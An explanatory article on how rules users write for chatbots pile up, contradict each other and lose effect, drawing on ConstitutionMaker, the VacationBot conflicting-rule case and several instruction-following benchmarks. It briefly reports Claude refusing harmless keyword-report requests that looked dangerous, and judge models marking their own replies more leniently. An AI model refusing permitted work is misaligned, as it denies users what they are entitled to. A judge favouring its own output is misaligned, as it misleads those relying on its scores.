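# Conflict and interference among the principles users write for a chatbot

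## How principles written by users build up in a chatbot's prompt

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. The prompt normally begins with the system prompt, which is standing text, followed by the conversation so far, including the user's latest message. Because the reply depends on the whole prompt, a person who can add a sentence to the system prompt can change how the chatbot behaves without writing code or retraining the model.

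A principle, or rule, is a plain-language instruction that a user writes for a chatbot, and all the principles in force for one chatbot make up its rule list. "Limit responses to 20 words" is a principle, and one user wrote "Act grumpy all the time". People often add rules one at a time, each in reaction to a single reply. After a while, some rules contradict or repeat each other, and some old ones no longer seem to have any effect. When the chatbot gives an odd answer, it is hard to know which rule caused it.

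Several products now give users a place to keep such rules. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes a text field that applies to all of a user's chats. It holds 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others, enough for 15 or 50 rules of 100 characters each. ChatGPT also keeps saved memories, which OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines as details the user has explicitly asked it to remember. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that, where the feature is available, ChatGPT saves some details without being asked, so text the user never wrote may also influence a reply. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* lists account-wide instructions, instructions for a single project, and styles. The owner of an organisation's account can add up to 3,000 characters of instructions that apply to every member, and Anthropic warns that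 "behavior may vary" when instructions directly contradict each other.

Programmers keep similar lists in project rule files, which a coding agent (a chatbot that edits software on its own) reads before it starts work. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is a case study of such rules. Their author added each one after a single failure. When an agent estimated several hours for jobs that take minutes, the author wrote a rule setting the normal estimate at one to five minutes. When the agent put an em dash in a cover letter although the prompt already prohibited it, the author installed an automatic check instead of rewording the rule.

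### From a reaction to a standing rule

*ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) provides a detailed record of people writing rules specifically for chatbots. The Google Research group built a web tool that turns a user's opinion of a reply into a principle, then watched people use it. They borrowed the word "principle" from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model rewrites replies that break written principles and is then trained on the rewritten versions. ConstitutionMaker does not train the model, so its principles affect replies only through the prompt.

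The tool addresses a common problem with chatbots. If a user tells a music chatbot to ask about her taste before it suggests anything, it will often comply, but only for that conversation. Writing such a request as a permanent rule proved difficult. In a first workshop, eight professionals with prompting experience spent 25 minutes writing principles for chatbots of their own choosing. They had to work out what they disliked about a reply, which was often only a feeling, and then turn it into an instruction that specified what should happen and when. Many replies were only passable, and participants found it difficult to imagine a better one without seeing it.

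So ConstitutionMaker shows three candidate replies at every turn. To produce them, it assembles a prompt from a description of the chatbot's purpose, the current list of principles, and the conversation up to the user's latest message. The user then picks a reply and reacts to it in one of three ways:

- **Kudos.** The tool offers three possible reasons why the reply is good. The user selects one or types her own.
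- **Critique.** The same, with reasons why the reply is bad.
- **Rewrite.** The user edits the reply into what she wanted.

A second prompt turns the reaction into a principle. For kudos and critiques, the prompt contains worked examples and draws on the conversation so that the principle is specific. For example, the complaint that the bot did not ask about the user's preferences might become an instruction to ask which genres or artists she listens to before recommending music. For a rewrite, the model first writes out how the two versions differ, then derives the principle from the difference. The new principle joins the list, where the user can edit it. The user can also rewind the conversation to see whether the replies have changed.

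When a conversation grows too long for the prompt, the tool deletes the oldest turns but keeps the principles. Restarting the conversation also keeps the principles, but deletes all the turns at once. A principle therefore stays in the prompt after the exchange that made its meaning clear is gone, and the model has only the wording to go by.

### What fourteen people wrote in twenty minutes

Petridis and colleagues tested the tool with 14 professionals at a large technology company, all of whom had written at least a few prompts before. The study was within-subjects, so each participant used both the full tool and a stripped-down baseline, which showed one reply at a time and left people to write their own rules. Participants spent 20 minutes with each version, writing rules for a trip-planning chatbot called VacationBot in one session and a meal-planning chatbot called FoodBot in the other.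 The researchers balanced the order and which version was paired with which chatbot.

Participants wrote about 50% more principles per chatbot with the full tool (6.78) than with the baseline (4.42). The difference is more informative than the absolute numbers, because the researchers had encouraged everyone to aim for at least ten. Twelve of the 14 participants preferred the full tool. Participants also rated their principles as better at guiding the bot with the full tool, at 5.79 on a seven-point scale against 4.0 with the baseline, but these ratings are impressions, since nobody counted how many replies followed each principle.

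The source of the extra rules matters for what happens as a list grows long. Baseline users mostly wrote a rule when the bot did something they disliked. One said, "If it's already doing the right thing it doesn't need a rule from me." Users of the full tool tended to scan the three candidates and praise the best one. Of their 95 principles, 40 came from kudos, 28 from critiques, 13 from rewrites and 14 from plain typing. About two fifths of these principles therefore described behaviour the bot had already shown.

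A principle can be useful even when it describes something the chatbot has already done, because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. One participant, planning a trip with two young children, asked VacationBot for hikes near Denali, and only one of the three candidate replies mentioned that the hikes suited small children. She praised that reply, which produced a principle about considering what the user had said earlier. Without that principle, the next reply might well have left the children out.

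But praise can also damage the behaviour it was meant to preserve. Another participant asked VacationBot to help narrow down some options, and the bot, which had no rule about this, asked him a series of questions. He liked this and chose a kudos that praised it for asking about his budget. The resulting principle was "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options." From then on the bot asked only about budget, because the principle was narrower than the behaviour that had prompted it, not because it conflicted with another rule.

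Baseline users had trouble with vague principles. One wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" for FoodBot, but he meant that it should ask about preferences and allergies before making a meal plan. Vague principles like this often changed nothing, which frustrated the users who wrote them, but they stay on the list until someone removes them.

The participants were experienced with prompts, worked for 20 minutes, and were pretending to design a bot for other people. Someone who has been adding to her own custom instructions for a year has probably written more rules under less careful conditions, and has no rewind button. The study is good evidence of how users turn a reaction into a rule, but it provides little evidence of how large such lists get in ordinary use.

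### Ten recommendations, then only one

The clearest conflict in the study came from a participant working on VacationBot with the baseline. He asked for recommendations for dog-friendly hotels in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the bot gave him three. He wanted more, so he wrote the principle "Provide >= 10 recommendations."

Later in the conversation, he asked VacationBot which place it recommended from a list of dog-friendly places with their prices (the paper calls them restaurants in one clause and hotels in the next). It gave the good points of every option. He wanted a single, decisive answer, so he wrote, "If I ask for a recommendation, give \*1\* recommendation only." With both principles in the prompt, VacationBot alternated between them.

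*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) lists two typical results of conflicting instructions: the model favours one of them, or it produces a muddled reply that tries to satisfy both. VacationBot favoured one instruction in each reply, but not always the same one. This may be the worse outcome for the user, because after any one reply he could believe he had fixed the problem.

Each rule was a sensible response to the reply he was reading. He wrote the first while browsing and the second while choosing, but he didn't mention the difference in either rule. The first rule has no condition, and the second rule's condition covers both situations because his original question about hotels was also a request for recommendations. If he had rewound the conversation to that question, the new rule would have applied and cut his ten hotels down to one.

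Users can easily miss a conflict between two principles while writing them, even if it is obvious when the two are side by side. A user who reacts to a single turn has the faulty reply on the screen, but the earlier replies that the new rule would spoil are further up, and the later ones do not exist yet. Petridis and colleagues attribute the conflicts to participants switching between two roles, the user who wants something from the bot and the designer who decides how it should behave in general. One participant thought it would be better to go through a whole conversation as a user before writing the rules. Another noticed that her principles belonged to different stages of the conversation and were hard to relate to each other in a flat list, so she wanted to draw the conversation's branches instead.

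Nor can the tool's automatic phrasing take the blame. The two VacationBot rules were handwritten, and conflicts came up in both versions.

A second group of researchers saw much the same tendency in people using BotDesigner, a tool for building chatbots by writing prompts alone. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of the researcher Qian Yang, describes how she and her colleagues followed ten people building a tutorial chatbot with it. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience. They tried prompts opportunistically and struggled to make systematic progress. According to Zamfirescu-Pereira, who led the study, people generalised too far from a single good or bad output. Almost any rule written in response to one reply carries that risk.

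### Do older rules fade?

Petridis and colleagues remark that as participants accumulated principles, it became increasingly likely that two of them would conflict, and harder to see how the whole list was affecting the conversation. Later writers could easily mistake these remarks for findings. The researchers observed conflicts but did not report how many there were or how the number changed with the length of the list.

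The remark is still plausible, because the number of pairs of rules that could conflict grows much faster than the list. A list of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 rules make 6 pairs, 7 rules make 21, and 40 rules make 780. If each pair had the same small chance of conflicting, doubling the list would roughly quadruple the expected number of conflicts. In practice, some pairs are less likely to conflict than others; a rule about tone seldom conflicts with a rule about prices. The growth in pairs also explains why the researchers proposed that a language model compare the principles two at a time.

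Their second remark is that a model might "forget" to apply older principles as people write more of them. They reported no observation of their own for this, and cited an earlier paper, *Herding AI Cats* (2023), by Zamfirescu-Pereira and several colleagues. That team had used BotDesigner to build a chatbot on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, that would talk a person through a recipe in the style of the cook Carla Lalli. In Zamfirescu-Pereira's summary, individual instructions for a specific behaviour often worked, but their effect depended heavily on how they were phrased and where they appeared in the prompt. Instructions did not always combine in intuitive ways, and it was very hard to get the model to admit that it did not know something. The team ended up with highly prescriptive prompts, which defeated much of the point of using a flexible model.

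That summary doesn't list forgetting, but two of the difficulties it does list could look like it. The model receives the whole list of rules at every turn, with no record of when the user wrote each one, so a rule's age can matter only indirectly. If the user adds new rules at the bottom, the oldest rule is also the furthest from the end. It shares the prompt with more rules than it did at first, perhaps including one that contradicts it. If VacationBot had given single recommendations for a few turns in a row, its author could reasonably have concluded that it had forgotten the rule about ten, even though that rule was still in the prompt, along with one that conflicted with it.

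The word has since acquired another sense. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) uses it for a test in which a model gets a formatting instruction along with one task, and then a second task is added. The amount of work grows in that test, but the number of rules stays the same.

Both papers from 2023 concern models of roughly the GPT-3 generation. Current models are far more capable, so the papers' accounts of how models behave may have aged badly, though their accounts of how people write rules have probably held up better. Interference between successive fixes still occurs. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes the development of a chatbot that probes physics students' understanding with questions and must not teach them the answer. As its developers repeatedly corrected the prompt, banning certain phrases increased the banned behaviour, an example added for clarity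 contaminated unrelated output, and some faults came back after being fixed. The developers could not find these failures by reading the prompt, but found them in transcripts of simulated conversations, especially those with personas designed to behave badly. This was a single specialised prompt written by experts, but it grew through successive corrections, as a user's list of principles does.

### Six rules on one list

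The following list combines six principles that different participants wrote. No single participant had all six. The first two are the VacationBot pair, the next three come from three other participants who worked on VacationBot, and the last comes from the first workshop. The wording is slightly shortened.

1. Provide at least 10 recommendations.
2. If I ask for a recommendation, give one recommendation only.
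3. Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options.
4. When the user mentions a location, ask about their interests before giving an itinerary.
5. Consider what the user said earlier when making recommendations.
6. Limit responses to 20 words.

Rule 6 is unconditional and applies at every turn, while Rule 2 is conditional and applies only when a stated condition holds. Petridis and colleagues drew this distinction after sorting 79 principles, mostly from the workshop. They found that the condition can concern the whole conversation so far, the user's latest message, or what the bot is about to do. Rule 3 is the last kind, because it applies when the bot is about to suggest a holiday. Some conditional rules also take several turns to carry out. For example, one user wanted a role-playing bot to put small obstacles in the player's way before letting him succeed, which can't be checked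 from a single reply.

Rules 1 and 2 are in hard conflict because no single reply can satisfy both when both apply. They don't conflict if the user asks what the weather is like in Lisbon, since that question doesn't call for any recommendations. A hard conflict between conditional rules can sit in a list for weeks until a question meets both conditions. Users create more of these conflicts than they intend when they carelessly leave out a rule's conditions. Whoever wrote rule 1 surely meant something narrower, but read literally, it requires ten recommendations in every reply. That also contradicts rule 3, because the bot would have to offer the options before asking about the budget.

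Rules 1 and 6 can be in soft conflict, where a reply can satisfy both but they are harder to follow together than apart. For example, a list of ten cities with one-word names fits into 20 words and leaves ten for the rest of the reply. A list of ten hotels with three-word names takes 30 words, so no reply can satisfy both rules and the conflict is hard. Whether the conflict is soft or hard therefore depends on the user's question as well as the rules.

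Rules 3 and 4 overlap because both make the bot ask a question before it suggests anything, and one short message could cover both budget and interests. They are not duplicates, because a duplicate requires the same behaviour as another rule, whatever its wording. "Find out what the traveller can spend before suggesting destinations" would duplicate rule 3 and could be deleted without losing anything, but deleting rule 4 would lose the question about interests. The overlap may still cause trouble. When rule 3 first took effect, VacationBot stopped asking about anything except the budget, so it would probably have neglected rule 4.

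Overload is a loss of adherence caused by the number of rules, even when none of them conflict. Suppose that VacationBot, with all six rules in its prompt, recommends a steakhouse to a user who said ten messages ago that she is a vegetarian. Rule 5 has failed, but the recommendation alone doesn't reveal why. Six rules may have been too many for the model, the 20-word limit may have left no room to mention her diet, or rule 5 may be so vague that it would have failed even as the only rule.

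## Measuring how many rules a chatbot follows as the list grows

To find out whether six rules are too many for VacationBot, someone has to collect many replies and check each one against every rule that applies to it. One unsuitable steakhouse recommendation isn't enough evidence. There are two ways to count the results. The per-rule rate is the share of applicable rules that the chatbot follows, averaged over replies. The all-rules rate is the share of replies in which it follows every applicable rule. If VacationBot breaks exactly one of six applicable rules in every reply, its per-rule rate is 83% and its all-rules rate is zero.

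As a list of rules grows, a chatbot can follow each rule as reliably as before and still follow the whole list less often. If it follows each rule with probability *p*, and breaking one rule doesn't change its chance of breaking another, it follows all *n* rules with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.95, that gives 0.60 for 10 rules and 0.36 for 20. A user with 20 such rules would find a broken rule in nearly two replies out of three, and might well conclude that the rules were interfering with each other, even though the chatbot follows each one as well as it would alone.

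So a falling all-rules rate does not by itself show that rules interfere. A falling per-rule rate does show some loss from the longer list, as long as the comparison covers the same rules. (A user who adds three difficult rules to seven easy ones will see the average drop without any rule getting worse.)

### Ten rules that never contradict each other

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) kept the task the same while increasing the number of rules. They took 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well, and attached between one and ten rules to each. A rule might require exactly two bullet points, ban commas, or forbid certain words. They worked out which of their 15 kinds of rule could clash and combined only compatible ones. This set, ManyIFEval, extends an earlier test, IFEval, which had at most three rules per prompt. It reuses IFEval's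 short programs for checking each kind of rule. A companion set, StyleMBPP, attaches up to six coding-style rules to 500 small programming problems.

On the writing tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's per-rule rate fell only from 0.95 with one rule to 0.93 with ten, while its all-rules rate fell from 0.95 to 0.48. The table compares five of the models with the *p*ⁿ baseline, setting *p* first to the rate for a single rule and then to the per-rule rate in a list of ten.

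| Model | Per-rule rate, one rule | Tenth power of that | Per-rule rate, ten rules | Tenth power of that | Measured all-rules rate, ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

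Predictions based on the single-rule rates are too optimistic, while those based on the rates from the list of ten come close to the measured result. Harada and colleagues made this comparison more carefully by multiplying the individual rates of the rules in each prompt. Their predictions for ten rules were off by 0.34 on average when they measured each rule alone, but by only 0.02 when they measured the rules within the list. So a chatbot follows each rule somewhat less often when the rule is part of a list, and its failures on different rules are roughly independent.

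The coding tasks show how much the averages can hide. GPT-4o's per-rule rate was 0.93 with one rule and 0.94 with six, but its all-rules rate fell from 0.93 to 0.68, close to the 0.69 that the baseline predicts.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a different problem on the same tasks. One of the six rules limits every line to 79 characters. Claude followed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate for the same rule fell from 99% to 20%. Claude's average per-rule rate with six rules was 0.80, which is what you get if it follows five rules about 96% of the time and the sixth almost never. Anyone looking only at the average would think Claude had become slightly worse at following every rule. The all-rules rate of 0.01 gives a better warning because it can never be higher than the rate for the least-followed rule, but identifying that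 rule requires a separate rate for each one.

It is unclear why compliance with the line-length rule collapsed. Two of the other rules require a licence notice and a written description of each function. Both add prose that must also fit within the limit, so the rules may be in soft conflict. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) identifies tension between rules as an important factor in the general decline.

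The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current products. Even then, the scores varied widely. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem in text before it answers, satisfied all ten writing rules in 78% of replies, compared with 21% for GPT-4o.

### Hundreds of keywords

Ten rules is a short list for someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tests up to 500 by using only one kind of rule. In its test, IFScale, a model writes a business report that must include certain words, and each word counts as a rule. Of 20 models from seven providers, the best included 68% of the words when given 500. That figure is the share of individual rules followed, not the share of reports that followed every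 rule.

The curves had three shapes, and *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) lists examples of each. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined in a roughly straight line, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, losing most of their accuracy early on. For someone adding rules one at a time, a straight-line decline means that each new rule lowers accuracy by about as much as the last. With a threshold, someone may add twenty rules with no visible harm and then find that ten more lower accuracy a lot.

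The 68% is now out of date. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 after a conference speaker said that models struggle with more than 150 to 200 instructions. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that three of the original models scored within 3 percentage points of their results from the year before on short lists, and within about 10 at 500 words. Newer models included all 500 words. Arize saw little decline until it expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words.

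DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words when the list reached about 750, and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Some failures on very long lists had causes other than forgetting. Claude refused some requests, apparently because certain combinations of random words looked dangerous, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning and produced little or no report.

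This company blog post is based on few runs (92 calls to GPT-5.5 in total, including trial runs), so the exact limits could easily shift in a larger test. But the jump from 68% to 100% at 500 words is too large to put down to noise. Arize also concludes that long, detailed instruction files are now viable. That conclusion depends on whether including a keyword is a fair stand-in for following a rule, which Arize lists as a caveat.

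### Thousands of keywords, but seven mixed rules

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on lists of one to twelve rules. GPT-5.5 did best by a wide margin, but the share of its replies that followed every rule still fell below 50% at seven rules. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below 50% at six rules and Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, although more than half of Gemini's replies left out the tags that were supposed to mark the answer, which may have affected its score.

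The same model can manage thousands of keywords but only a handful of Vasileva's rules partly because the two tests score differently. A report with 99% of 5,000 keywords would score zero if it had to include them all, because it is missing 50. The rules also differ. A keyword can go anywhere in the report, and once the model has written it, the rule stays satisfied. One of Vasileva's 36 kinds of rule forbids a certain letter, so the model can break it with any word it writes. Others require an exact number of paragraphs or a sentence that correctly states its own number of words.

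These are hard rules. Averaged over all 15 models, replies satisfied even a single rule only 71% of the time. Each additional rule then reduced the average per-rule rate to about 92% of its previous value:

per-rule rate with *n* rules ≈ 72.0% × 0.922ⁿ⁻¹

Vasileva fitted this formula to lists of up to eight rules, and it predicted the rates for lists of nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. Rules about structure lost about twice as much of their initial rate per added rule as rules about particular words. Some failures were near misses. For example, a reply of 48 words fails a rule that requires 50, though few readers would mind.

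At eight rules, the average per-rule rate was 41% and the all-rules rate was 5.7%. The baseline gives a much lower all-rules rate, because 0.41 to the eighth power is less than 0.1%. At least part of the gap arises because the averages mix strong and weak models. For example, if one model follows each rule 90% of the time and another never follows any, their average per-rule rate is 45%, and the eighth power of that is 0.2%. But the better model satisfies all eight rules in 43% of its replies, so the true average is over 21%. Within individual models, Vasileva found only a weak correlation between failures on different rules, averaging 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The baseline is still useful, but only when calculated from a single model's rates.

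Vasileva rejected combinations of rules that no reply could satisfy. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, deliberately kept them, reasoning that nobody screens real prompts either. They drew up to 20 rules at random from a pool of 22, such as using the word "therefore", staying under 50 words, or answering in JSON, a strict data format that programs can read. With one rule, all three models had a per-rule rate of about 0.96. With 20 rules, the rate fell to 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.20 for GPT-5-mini.

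Part of the fall in scores was unavoidable. The JSON rule is incompatible with nine others in the pool, and a list of 20 leaves out only two rules, so any list of 20 with the JSON rule also includes at least seven that conflict with it. A reply in valid JSON breaks those seven and can't score above 0.65. The ranking of the models also changed with the task. GPT-5-mini was last on advice and mathematics but nearly tied with Sonnet on code, so a model's rank on one kind of request may not predict how it will handle another.

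### Up to 160 rules, in four formats

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested the range between these short lists and IFScale's hundreds of rules, on models including Claude Sonnet 5. Each model was asked to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, an exact first word, an exact closing sentence, and no exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Programs checked every rule. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

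Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied every rule in 94% of replies with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, none of its 160 replies did. The other four models, including Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku, all scored 2% or less at 80 rules.

The *p*ⁿ baseline shows how far the all-rules rate would fall if each rule remained as reliable as it was in the list of ten. For Claude Sonnet 5, that rate would have been 88% with 20 rules, 77% with 40 and 60% with 80. The measured rates fell far faster, even though Eliav points out that the added rules were easier than the five fixed ones, which should have made the decline gentler than the baseline. So a fairly recent model did lose reliability as the list grew. This doesn't prove that the model was overloaded, because dozens of required words also had to fit into an essay of limited length.

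Eliav also presented every list in four formats: plain text, flowing prose, a table, and Markdown, which marks headings and bullet points with symbols. Markdown had no consistent advantage over plain text, and one model, Qwen 35B, did better with plain text at five of the six list lengths. The large exception was Gemini Flash, whose per-rule rate with 40 rules was 18 percentage points lower for prose than for plain text. Many of the affected replies contained a fragment of what looked like the model's own rule-checking instead of an essay. Moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5. Reformatting a list that has stopped working is therefore unlikely to fix it.

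### Can a model's limit be a number of rules?

These results differ so much that it makes little sense to say a model can follow 7 rules or 5,000. Kutomanov argues that the number of rules is a bad measure of load in all of these tests. The rules differ in difficulty, and they all apply to the same piece of writing, so each new one also makes the task harder. In ManyIFEval, for example, a limit on length leaves less room for everything else. In IFScale, every word has to fit into one coherent report, and the test rejects a bare list of words. With Eliav's rules, the all-rules rate reaches zero so early that the second half of the range shows no differences.

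His alternative uses rules that are almost meaningless. The chatbot receives a text of unconnected words and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. One replacement never affects whether another is correct, and a program can check every position. Because a word can appear many times, a single request yields many separate trials. Kutomanov then fits a statistical model to the results and estimates how many rules the chatbot can follow at a chosen success rate, with a margin of error. He calls this number the chatbot's instruction capacity.

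He measured only GPT-4o mini, using 2,958 requests and 642,430 trials. It could follow about 37 or 38 rules at a success rate of 95%, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. The limit therefore depends on how often each rule applies, even when the rules are identical and independent.

Kutomanov's objections are sound, and other researchers could use his method to compare models fairly. The method is much less useful to someone with a list of 40 preferences. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and nobody has shown how many word replacements are equivalent to an instruction like "consider what the user said earlier". Kutomanov hopes eventually to express the load of any prompt as a number of word replacements, but for now the capacity applies only to the word replacement task itself.

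### Real prompts and rules that apply only sometimes

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that are more like the ones people write. It takes the system prompts of 50 real agents, 40 from the software-sharing site GitHub and 10 from industry, and combines them with realistic requests to make 707 test cases. These average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules each. The rules cover style, content, format and the use of software tools, and many are conditional.

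No model followed more than 59.8% of the individual rules, and none followed every applicable rule in more than 27.2% of cases. Harada and colleagues tested several of the same models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the absolute figures are probably out of date. The difference between kinds of rule is more interesting. o1-mini, which had the highest per-rule rate, followed 59.8% of the rules stated outright but only 37.5% of the conditional ones.

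To find out why models broke conditional rules, Qi and colleagues took the ones that four models had broken, deleted the conditions so the rules always applied, and tested the models again. In more than 30% of cases, the model then followed the rule, so it had been able to do what the rule required but had misjudged whether the condition was met. In the remaining cases, it still broke the rule.

The tests made entirely of keywords and formatting rules can't detect this kind of error, because every rule in them applies to every reply. In a user's list, most rules may not apply to a given message. Suppose a list has 40 conditional rules, three of which apply to the current message, and the chatbot follows each applicable rule 95% of the time. The baseline chance of a perfect reply is then 0.95³, or 86%. If all 40 rules applied, it would be 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. On these assumptions, the results for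 long lists of keywords greatly underestimate how often a chatbot would reply perfectly when given a long list of conditional rules.

But they could also be too optimistic, since the other 37 rules are still in the prompt, and the model has to recognise that none of them applies. None of these experiments adds dormant rules while keeping the number of applicable ones fixed, so the effect of a dormant rule remains unknown. A conditional rule, unlike a keyword rule, can also go wrong by taking effect when it shouldn't. If VacationBot gives a single hotel to a user who asked to see all the options, it has applied a rule about recommendations to the wrong question. Qi and colleagues left a rule out of the score whenever its condition wasn't met, so this kind of mistake would not have lowered the model's score.

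### When a model marks the replies

A program can count words or find a comma, but it can't tell whether a reply took the user's diet into account. Researchers often use a language model to judge rules like that. Harada and colleagues tested how reliable such a judge is by having GPT-4o mark replies that programs had already checked. With five rules, 57.4% of replies satisfied every rule according to the programs, and 81.5% according to GPT-4o. With ten rules, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%.

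A fairly small error per rule is enough to produce this gap. If failures are independent, the programs' all-rules rate of 21.3% with ten rules corresponds to a per-rule rate of about 86%, and the judge's 65.7% corresponds to about 96%. A judge that overestimates the per-rule rate by ten percentage points therefore triples the share of replies that appear perfect. It also hides most of the decline between five rules and ten, where GPT-4o lost almost two thirds of its perfect replies by the programs' count but only about a fifth by the judge's.

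The programs' figures match GPT-4o's own results on the same tasks, so the judge was apparently marking replies from the same model, which may have made it more lenient. Kutomanov's review of earlier work mentions an experiment in which GPT-4o and Gemini each gave higher marks to their own replies. Judges can also be too strict. In another test he describes, the judge rejected 11.5% of correct replies. A newer judge may well do better than GPT-4o, but the only way to know its error on a particular list is to check some of its verdicts by hand.

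The wording of the judge's instructions also affects how well its ratings match those of human experts. In one test in Kutomanov's review, a judge agreed with experts 88% of the time when its prompt described how each requirement had been added, but 67% of the time when the prompt asked it to rate overall quality. It is therefore safer to ask the judge whether the reply mentions the user's budget before naming a destination than to ask whether the reply is good.

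Checking programs also make mistakes, but their mistakes are easier to find. Anand and Chattaraj changed their checking policies after a pilot audit, and the change reversed 8% of the verdicts. When people later labelled about 500 replies, 18 of the 19 checks matched their labels every time and one matched 80% of the time. The audit also found a bug in the check for title length.

### Testing one's own list

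A user can find out whether her own rules are working by running a small test, but not from any published score. For each rule, she needs a way to check whether the chatbot followed it, some messages it applies to, and enough replies to distinguish a real pattern from chance.

Some of the six rules for VacationBot are easy to check. A word processor can show whether a reply exceeds 20 words. To check a rule about the number of recommendations, a person or a judge model first has to identify the recommendations, and then they can be counted. Qi and colleagues used a similar combination for many of their rules. "Consider what the user said earlier" is harder to check because it doesn't describe anything visible in the reply. It has to be tested with a specific case, such as whether the chatbot recommends a steakhouse to a user who has said she is a vegetarian. If nobody can think of such a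 case for a rule, the rule is probably too vague for the chatbot to follow as well.

The best source of test messages is the user's own past conversations, because they contain the questions she really asks. Each conditional rule needs several messages that meet its condition and a few that nearly do. For example, "Which of these hotels would you choose?" should trigger the rule about giving only one recommendation, and "What hotels are there near the beach?" probably shouldn't. She should write down which rules ought to apply to each message before she reads the replies, since she may be tempted to decide afterwards that a broken rule was never relevant. Some rules also need a few earlier turns of conversation, which should be the same in every test.

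Because replies vary, one per message isn't enough. How many she needs depends on how much less often the chatbot follows the rule. A fall from 97% to 2%, as with the limit on line length, will be obvious within five or ten replies. Smaller falls are much harder to detect. If a chatbot follows a rule in 18 replies out of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 70% and 97%. To detect a fall from 95% to 85% reliably, she would need about 140 replies with the rule alone and another 140 with the full list. Spreading them over many different messages is better than repeating a few, because replies to the same message tend to succeed or fail together.

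Now she can compare how well the chatbot follows each rule alone and in the full list, using the same model and messages. Every test should start in a new chat, with memory off if the product allows it. She can score one set of replies made with the full list against every rule, but each rule needs its own set of replies when it is tested alone. With 20 rules, 10 messages per rule and 3 replies per message, that makes 600 replies for the rules alone and up to 600 more for the full list. Someone working by hand would do better to start with the three or four rules she cares about most or that seem to have stopped working. She should also repeat the test when the product switches to a new model, because the results above differ so much between models.

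Shortening the list won't fix a rule that fails even on its own. The wording may be vague, or the model may be bad at what the rule requires. For example, GPT-4o wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time when that was its only rule. If a rule works alone but fails in the full list, the other rules are causing the failure, though the comparison doesn't show whether the cause is one particular rule or the number of rules.

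If every rule does well in both conditions but the user still sees too many flawed replies, she can take the messages to which the same rules apply, multiply the rates those rules had in the full list, and compare the product with the all-rules rate. If the two are close, small risks from each rule are adding up, and she can reduce the flaws by making individual rules more reliable or by having fewer rules apply at once. If the all-rules rate is well above the product, the failures cluster in a few bad replies, as they would if the chatbot sometimes refused to answer. A rate well below the product is more worrying, because it means the chatbot tends to break one rule when it follows another. If VacationBot had given ten recommendations half the time and one recommendation the other half, each of those two rules would have had a rate of 50%. The product is 25%, but no reply would have satisfied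 both rules.

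## Telling overload apart from rules that hinder each other

When a rule works alone but fails in the full list, the list may be too long, or another rule may be interfering with it. Removing almost any rule should help a little if the list is too long, but if two rules conflict, removing others does nothing. VacationBot could lose its rules about budgets and interests and still switch between recommending ten hotels and recommending one, because both rules about recommendations would remain, so its author needs to reword one of them.

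Overload can also occur without conflict. In Kutomanov's word-replacement test, GPT-4o mini made more mistakes as the number of independent rules grew. Most real lists probably have some overload and some conflict, and either could lower the rate at which a chatbot follows each rule.

### Ten rules with the contradictions removed

Elder and colleagues at IBM tried to measure how much conflict contributes. Their test set, ScaledIF, takes 538 queries from IFEval and adds ten new rules to each, drawn from 26 kinds that a program can check. The researchers rejected values that would make two rules contradict each other. For example, no list both requires and bans the same word, and a list that asks for three paragraphs must allow at least 30 words.

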